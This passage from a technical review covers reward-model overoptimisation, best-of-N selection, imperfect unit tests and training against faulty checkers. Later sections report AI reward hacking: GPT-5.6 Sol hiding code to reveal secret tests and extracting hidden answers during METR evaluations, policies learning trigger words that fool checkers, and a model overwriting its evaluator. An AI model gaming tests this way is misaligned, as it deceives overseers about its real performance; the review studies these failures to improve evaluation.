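where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 90% and a score of 0, while a bad answer has a probability of 10% and, by mistake, a score of 2. With $\beta=1$ the bad answer's probability rises to 45%, and with $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 86%.

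Best-of-N needs no training, and its KL divergence from the original policy depends only on $N$. Let $u$ be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ it has the density $Nu^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ answers must all score lower. If there are no ties, the divergence is

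$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 3.6 for 100 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Testing how far a reward model can be trusted requires the true preference for a huge number of answers, and asking people would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

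The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the original policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above. The first formula peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-N would peak at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates, and the whole gain would be gone by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. It then predicted results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data they had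 already seen.

Larger proxies reached higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting preferences. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't help. Policy size had little effect on where the peak fell, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

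Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, so a developer could do as well by ending an unpenalised run at the right moment. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a divergence budget that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

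The shrinkage formula from the first section can't explain the fall, because it assumes normally distributed errors, and with those a higher proxy score always means a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if the longer answer is the better one in every training pair, the proxy may reward length, and the policy then writes far longer answers than readers want. Another possible cause is that the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

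The gold model also leaves out the errors people make when they pick something other than what they really want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiments below all use a model in place of people, so none of them measures this kind of error.

### How much gain a set of comparisons allows

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they found no tidy formula for it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They start from a deliberately simple model in which every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution. The gain then obeys

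$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\Delta$ is the new policy's average true reward minus the original policy's, which is $\mu$, the mean over all answers.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers.
- $K$ is the KL budget, the largest average divergence from the original policy that the developer allows.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons, on pairs chosen before anyone knows the rewards.
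- $p$ is the chance that any given answer is suitable for a given question. It roughly measures how useful comparisons made for one question are for another.

Each of the two terms inside the minimum has its own short proof.

The limit from $K$ uses an inequality that holds for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$ with finite averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

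To see why, reweight $Q$ in proportion to $e^f$. The divergence of $P$ from the reweighted distribution equals the right side minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative. Now let $Q$ describe the original policy and $P$ the new one, and set $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the true reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. The original policy chooses without information about rewards, so under $Q$ the reward is an ordinary normal draw and $\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]=t^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives $t\Delta\le K+t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

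$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 100 candidates, with $K=3.6$, the limit is 2.7σ, slightly above the 2.51σ reached with perfect information in the first section's example.

The limit from $M$ starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. An answer that appears in none of them has an expected reward of $\mu$ whatever the labels are, so choosing it adds nothing to the expected gain. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of $Z$, the largest value of $R_i-\mu$ among the compared answers that suit the question, or zero if none is positive. The number $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those answers. That sum has at most $2pM$ terms on average, each averaging $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

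$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Because the exponential curves upwards, $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is no larger than $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta\le\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so its smallest value is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits hold, so the lower one applies.

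Suppose every answer suits every question, so $p=1$. The ceiling from the data is then about 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and about 5.4σ with 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much labelling raises it by only 38%. To make full use of the extra data, the developer would also have to raise the KL budget from 7.6 to 14.5 nats, which for best-of-N means sampling about 5.4 million candidates instead of 5,400.

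Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the budget at about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. But nobody knows $p$ for a real set of comparisons, and its value matters a lot. With $p=0.01$, the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons falls from 3.9σ to 2.5σ. The rule is more useful for deciding how to change a budget that already works. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can rise by about 2.3 nats, which allows roughly ten times as many candidates.

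Aouad and colleagues also show how to come reasonably close to the ceiling by taking $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair. With 1,000 comparisons this ranks 44 answers, the best of which averages 2.2σ. With 1,000,000 it ranks 1,414 answers, and the best averages 3.3σ. The same law holds for noisy labels once there are enough of them. With error-free labels, a knockout tournament would do better, since 1,000 comparisons can find the best of 1,001 answers, which averages 3.2σ. The construction can't use a tournament because it fixes all the pairs in advance, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

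### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter judge

In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They took 1,000 questions that users had asked on a public chatbot-comparison site and sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. Pairing the answers gave 300 comparisons per question and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

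Each proxy was tested on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, Aouad and colleagues tried best-of-N with $N$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They fitted the peaks with formulas of the form $a+bf(M)$. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ gave an $R^2$ of 0.992 and $\log M$ gave 0.990, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They repeated the analysis with a different method, which reweights the 8,192 answers by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy's score, as the ideal RL policy would. Its fits include these:

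| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, error-free | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, error-free | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it is much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better, and with error-free labels the difference is statistically significant. But between 600 and 300,000 comparisons the two curves have almost the same shape, and a linear function of $\log M$ fits $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of about 0.998.

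The choice of formula matters more for predictions. For an increase from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts a gain 0.85 times as large as the gain from 600 to 300,000, while $\log M$ predicts one 1.1 times as large. Under both formulas, each further gain needs many times more data than the last.

The theory also explains the experiment less directly than the fits suggest. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but all the test answers in the experiment were new, so the entire gain came from the proxies' ability to generalise. The theory represents that ability only through $p$. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed either, and were skewed towards low values in the four test questions that Aouad and colleagues examined.

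These tests did not train a policy. Both methods only choose among, or reweight, answers that the original model had already written, whereas RL can produce answers that the model would almost never have written. The peaks also depend on the gold model having picked the best $N$ for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would have to estimate the best $N$ and would usually fall somewhat short of the peak. The fits cover only how the peak grows with $M$, so they don't test the rule for setting $K$.

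### Using several reward models at once

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another trained slightly differently may not. Coste and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data, but with different random starting values for the last layer and a different order of examples. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance.

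Suppose five models give answer A scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B scores of 4.0, 3.5, 3.5, 3.0 and −1.0.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The mean selects B, while the two cautious rules select A because the models' scores for B vary so much. Choosing A is right if the four high scores for B are mistaken, but wrong if the low score is mistaken.

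In simulations with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, ensembles improved the final result of best-of-N over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were error-free, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 candidates, but the mean showed some when labels were noisy. In RL, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably lowering the final quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which did noticeably lower it.

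Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are versions of one formula. For $k$ reward models with scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$, it is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\!\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-R_i/\beta}\right).$$

With a very large $\beta$ the formula gives the mean score, and with a very small one it gives the lowest. In between, if the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. For scores that are far from normal, such as answer B's, this simpler expression is only an approximation and can be badly wrong. At $\beta=0.25$ the full formula gives B about −0.6, but the approximation gives −4.1, far below the lowest of the five scores.

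Hahami and colleagues propose using the same $\beta$ here as in the KL penalty, which would save developers from tuning $\lambda$. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not be equal, so this is a convenient default and not a consequence of the theory. Their paper has no experiments, but it does point out that small ensembles estimate variance poorly. With five models, the typical error is about 71%, and by the same formula, reducing it to 10% would take 201 models.

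A more basic problem is that the members of an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way, so disagreement between them reveals noise but not bias. If the training data make long answers look better than they are, all five models will probably overrate long answers, and the variance in their scores will stay low. Eisenstein and colleagues observed policies exploiting misleading features that every member rewarded. Using the lowest score can also do worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are very similar.

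Ensembles may also be an expensive way to get this protection. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a method that needs only one reward model. It builds on GRPO's comparison of each answer with its group's average, and asks how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before an answer crossed that average. For answer $j$ this distance is

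$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

where $A_j$ is the answer's advantage, $h_j$ is the list of numbers that the last layer receives for that answer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average list. The trainer multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the degree of caution. With $\epsilon=0.1$, an answer with a distance of 0.6 keeps 83% of its advantage and one with a distance of 0.2 keeps 50%. If the distance is below 0.1, the multiplier is negative and training pushes the other way.

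In most settings on summarisation and instruction-following, this method won more comparisons, as scored by the gold model, than an ensemble with the variance rule. But it considers only changes to the last layer, so it can miss errors that arise earlier in the network. An ensemble whose members differ only by chance has a similar limitation. Fixing either problem requires new information about the answers the policy now produces.

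### Collecting fresh comparisons

A reward model learns from the original policy's answers, but optimisation produces different ones. Developers can therefore train in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to predict that if a single run is split into $k$ rounds that together cover the same distance $d$, the final gold score will be $\beta d\log k$ higher. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\beta d$, and going from three to four only $0.29\beta d$.

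In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round but never closed, and for most methods the gains levelled off after the third round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive at that distance.

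Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Some of the benefit comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's model, so fresh comparisons help even when the total stays the same. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds added little with 70-million-parameter models. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

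Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's training. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, a policy that had overoptimised usually didn't recover, even with a better reward model. The prediction by Gao and colleagues assumes that the distance covered in successive rounds adds up. Restarting departs from that assumption, so the agreement on diminishing returns may be partly a coincidence.

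Google DeepMind took the idea further by updating after every batch and using an ensemble to decide what to ask. The method in Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 questions.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, which share one large reward model, predicts the preference for every pair of answers to a question.
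3. For each question, the program sends the labeller the pair on which those predictions vary most.
4. The trainer updates the reward model with the 64 new labels, then updates the policy, and the next batch begins.

In one example, the task was to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions varied least for the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would reveal almost nothing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral.", where a choice would settle the right answer. The ensemble is used here to find useful questions, not to lower suspicious scores, and it increases the parameter count by less than 5%.

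With a 9-billion-parameter policy, Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 labels of the original policy's answers. Even without the ensemble, updating after every batch beat ordinary RLHF, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the saving. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

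They also project that a million labels would match a billion under ordinary RLHF, a thousandfold reduction. They got this figure by extending two fitted curves, the one for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested. The tenfold reduction in labels was measured, although the same model supplied the labels and judged the final answers.

If quality grows roughly as Aouad and colleagues describe, a tenfold saving in labels equates to a fairly small difference in quality. With $p=1$, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises their ceiling only from 4.6σ to 5.1σ. This is a rough guide, because their law doesn't cover pairs chosen in response to earlier labels. The saving matters most when each judgement is slow or expensive, such as an expert's review of a long report.

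## Choosing among many attempts with imperfect tests

Checking a program with unit tests takes much less effort than having an expert review it. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. A language model can therefore keep writing programs for the same problem until one passes, and nobody has to read the failures. But tests cover only some inputs, so they can accept a wrong program, which is called a false positive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task that asks for only the positive numbers in a list. One program also turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

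### How accurate the accepted programs are

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt is correct, $\tau$ the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and $f$ the share of wrong programs that they accept. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $\tau p$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The accuracy among accepted programs is therefore

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

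Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 300 correct programs, which all pass, and 700 wrong ones, of which 70 pass. Of the 370 accepted programs, 81% are correct. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, 50 correct and 95 wrong programs pass, so only 34% of the accepted programs are correct.

More attempts at the same problem change neither figure. Every attempt has the same odds, so a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. More attempts only raise the chance that something passes. With $s$ for the denominator above, which is the chance that an attempt passes, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct program after $N$ attempts as

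$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

For the model with the 5% success rate, the chance of selecting a correct program is 27% after ten attempts and 34% after fifty. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the fifty programs is correct, but the tests can't distinguish it from the wrong ones that also pass. Rerunning the same tests doesn't help because their errors are systematic, so a wrong program that passed once will normally pass again.

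Tests can also reject correct programs. If they never accept a wrong one, this only means that more attempts are needed. If they sometimes do, rejecting correct programs also lowers accuracy, because accuracy depends on the ratio of $f$ to $\tau$. If the tests above accepted only half of the correct programs, accuracy would fall from 81% to 68%.

Subtracting $p$ from the accuracy gives the most that retrying can add to a single attempt:

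$$\frac{p(1-p)(\tau-f)}{s}.$$

The difference $\tau-f$ is called Youden's index, $J$. Retrying helps whenever $J$ is above zero, meaning that correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) finds the same dependence on $J$ in a more general analysis that also covers methods limiting how far the accepted answers may differ from the model's usual ones.

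### Why accuracy falls across a set of problems

Suppose half of a set of problems are easy, with a 30% success rate, and half are hard, with a 5% success rate. The tests are the same as before, and the model tries each problem until a program passes or it runs out of attempts. These are the expected results for 1,000 problems:

| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy among accepted | Correct minus wrong |
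|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 83 | 68% | 92 |
| 3 | 369 | 194 | 66% | 175 |
| 6 | 485 | 288 | 63% | 197 |
| 20 | 570 | 408 | 58% | 162 |
| 50 | 578 | 422 | 58% | 156 |

Allowing more attempts doesn't change the accuracy of accepted programs on any given problem, but it changes which problems they come from. For easy problems, a program usually passes the tests within a few attempts, so the programs that pass later come mostly from hard problems, where about two in three accepted programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is six attempts, even if computing is free. If wrong programs do no harm, more attempts are always better.

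The number of failures before a pass therefore helps predict whether the passing program is correct. In this example, the first program to pass is correct 68% of the time if it was the first attempt, but only 41% of the time if it was the tenth.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a budget covers many problems, a developer solves more of them by making one attempt at each unsolved problem in turn than by retrying each one until an attempt passes. The paper extends the proof to imperfect tests with $J$ above zero. With a very large set of the problems above, 100 attempts at 100 different problems give on average 17.5 correct programs and about 8 wrong ones. Using the 100 attempts to retry each problem until an attempt passes gives 12 correct and about 9 wrong.

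### What resampling experiments found

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests to accept or reject programs, then checked the accepted ones against the far more extensive tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model made at least 200 attempts at every HumanEval task and 50 at every MBPP task.

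Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. These models' accepted programs were often less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor original tests. The false positives were also worse in other ways, such as ignoring the naming style the prompt asked for.

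To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct accepted program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8. They did not count the computing used. The best number was often below ten, and with a penalty of 4 it was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. False positives increased much faster with more attempts for some models than for others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

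The extended tests are also imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, cites an inspection of programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half of those programs were wrong. The measured gap on MBPP may therefore be too large, though this doesn't affect the argument for a ceiling.

Iyengar later measured the share of wrong programs that pass the tests on HumanEval, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The two results are compatible, though they look like opposites, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. With invented success rates of 10% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one, the formula gives accuracies of 88% and 97%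 among accepted programs. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, probably because they affect only unusual inputs.

### When a higher score is a worse sign

If a test only passes or fails each answer, making more attempts at a problem improves the result up to a ceiling. If the test gives a graded score, choosing the best-scoring of N attempts (best-of-N) can also make the result worse as N grows, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are worthless and score 0, 9% are worth 0.8 and score 0.8, and 1% are worthless but score 1.0 by mistake. The best-scoring answer has an average true value of 0.56 with 25 candidates, 0.29 with 100, and almost zero with 1,000, because a larger set is more likely to include an overrated answer, which is then chosen.

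Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how much of this loss is avoidable. Their result depends on how well the original model covers the answers one would want. For a target policy $\pi^\star$ and original policy $\pi_0$, they measure this coverage by an average ratio, where Jia and colleagues used the largest one:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

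If the target policy always gives one particular answer, and the original model gives it 5% of the time, $C$ is 20. Despite the name, a larger $C$ means worse coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the score's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. Huang and colleagues proved that every method, however much computing it uses, falls short of the target policy by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ in some cases.

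For scores between 0 and 1, they bound the shortfall of best-of-N by a constant times

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because best-of-N can make an answer, including one that the score overrates, up to $N$ times as probable as before. The average squared error can therefore grow from $\varepsilon^2$ to $N\varepsilon^2$. Even at the best $N$, the shortfall can be of the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the best possible method. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. If the target policy makes no answer much more probable than it was, well-tuned best-of-N comes close to the best possible result.

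Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, chooses an answer as follows:

1. It samples many answers and scores them.
2. It gives an answer with score $\hat r$ a weight of $(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta$, or zero if that is negative. The setting $\beta$ controls the degree of caution, and the program picks $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1.
3. It samples again and accepts each new answer with a probability proportional to its weight. The first one accepted is the output.

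In the example above, $\beta=0.04$ gives $\lambda=0.42$. Good answers get a weight of 9.5 and overrated ones 14.5. Multiplying each weight by how common that kind of answer is gives an 85.5% chance of choosing a good answer and a 14.5% chance of choosing an overrated one. The average true value is 0.68, which is higher than best-of-N reaches at any $N$, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce it. But $\beta$ has to suit the problem, because at 0.002 the method would choose only overrated answers.

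Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school maths problems, using a reward model to score the answers. As $N$ grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the cautious method didn't fall. With a pass-or-fail test, however, the cautious method can't favour correct programs over incorrect ones that also pass, because all passing programs get the same score and so the same weight.

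### Dividing compute between attempts and checks

A developer can also use part of the budget to check each attempt more times. Iyengar's October 2026 study examined when this is worthwhile, using published answers from language models and the verdicts of eight other models acting as judges. Each check was the verdict of a randomly chosen judge, and multiple checks were combined by majority vote.

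The benefit depended on whether the judges made the same mistakes. On the competition problems of MATH-500, a third of all wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one check to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The share of problems that ended with a correct answer hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine checks cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter. The share of correct final answers rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 with 64.

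Iyengar's method, SPLIT, takes a pilot sample of attempts, typically 32 per problem, for which the true results are known. It estimates the success rate and the judges' error rates, including how often they err together, and predicts the result of each way of dividing the budget. Iyengar then tested SPLIT's choices on other problems. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best division in hindsight when a check uses as much of the budget as an attempt.

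| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One check per attempt | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine checks per attempt | 1.69 | 3.84 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best level of screening depended on the number of attempts at each bug. With one attempt and no screening, an agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs. When a language model screened the repairs and rejected those it rated more likely wrong than right, the agent fixed only 25.1%, because the screen rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no others to submit. SPLIT used no screening with one attempt, lenient screening with two, and stricter screening with four or more.

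In every setting tested, SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Some simple rules did almost as well in particular settings. For example, on programming-contest problems with real tests, always using the strongest model was only 0.3 points worse, which could easily be chance. SPLIT also needs true results from the model that will do the work, since a stronger model's mistakes may pass the same tests more often.

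### When the model looks for flaws in the tests

So far $f$ has been fixed by the tests and the model's ordinary mistakes, but a capable agent can raise it by searching for flaws in the tests. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a program searched for wrong repairs that would pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one try and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

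In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited such flaws without being asked to. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

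METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended enormously on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

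METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats. Still, the same model's estimate differs more than twentyfold depending on whether the passes are counted as successes. A developer who kept every attempt that passed would be applying the rule in the third row.

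### Training on faulty tests

During training, the policy can also learn to produce wrong answers that the tests accept. Random errors do less damage. If a correct answer gets a mark of 1 with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, their average marks differ by $\tau-f=J$ instead of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark, so if it doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, these errors multiply the average update by $J$ without changing its direction.

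In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the trainers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, which gives $J=0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct marks. Qwen results on this test need some caution, since another study raised a related model's score by 21 points with random rewards, possibly because the model had already seen the test problems. But in the reversed-marks experiment, the model learned nothing when half of the marks were wrong ($J=0$), so the signal that remained at 40% probably did matter. Other models tolerate less, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of marks reversed.

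Errors that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous. In work the survey covers, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker accepted answers for containing the word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained policy's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:".

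Not every gap in a set of tests leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on MBPP's original tests, which some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these false positives inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The false positives also didn't become more common over 800 updates, so the model apparently didn't find a general trick for passing, like the one it found with "python".

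This evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and none trained agents on long tasks like METR's. An agent can cheat especially easily if it can edit its own tests. In one coding experiment, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its true success rate ended at 1.2%.

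Repairing the tests is often the easiest remedy. For MBPP, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong code, and fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. Having a language model write the new tests is risky, since in one audit 62% of such repairs rejected the known correct solution.

Trainers can also use true results for some of the updates. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker at every tenth update was enough when the faulty checker had only made training plateau. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second update, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Such frequent checks are practical for arithmetic, but not when each true result takes days.

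## Choosing a training recipe from smaller or shorter runs

True results are slowest and most expensive to get when developers are improving the training recipe, which is everything they decide before training starts, such as the text to learn from and the settings of the training program. The true result is the quality of a finished full-size model, and few developers can afford to train one for every recipe. Pre-training alone made up more than 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Developers therefore try recipes on smaller models, or start many runs and stop the unpromising ones early.

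### Ranking collections of text with small models

Measuring how often experiments on small models identify the right training text for large models requires training the large models too. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 collections of text, or corpora. On each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds per size to vary the starting parameters and the order of the text. The project produced 1,050 models and used about 820,000 GPU-hours.

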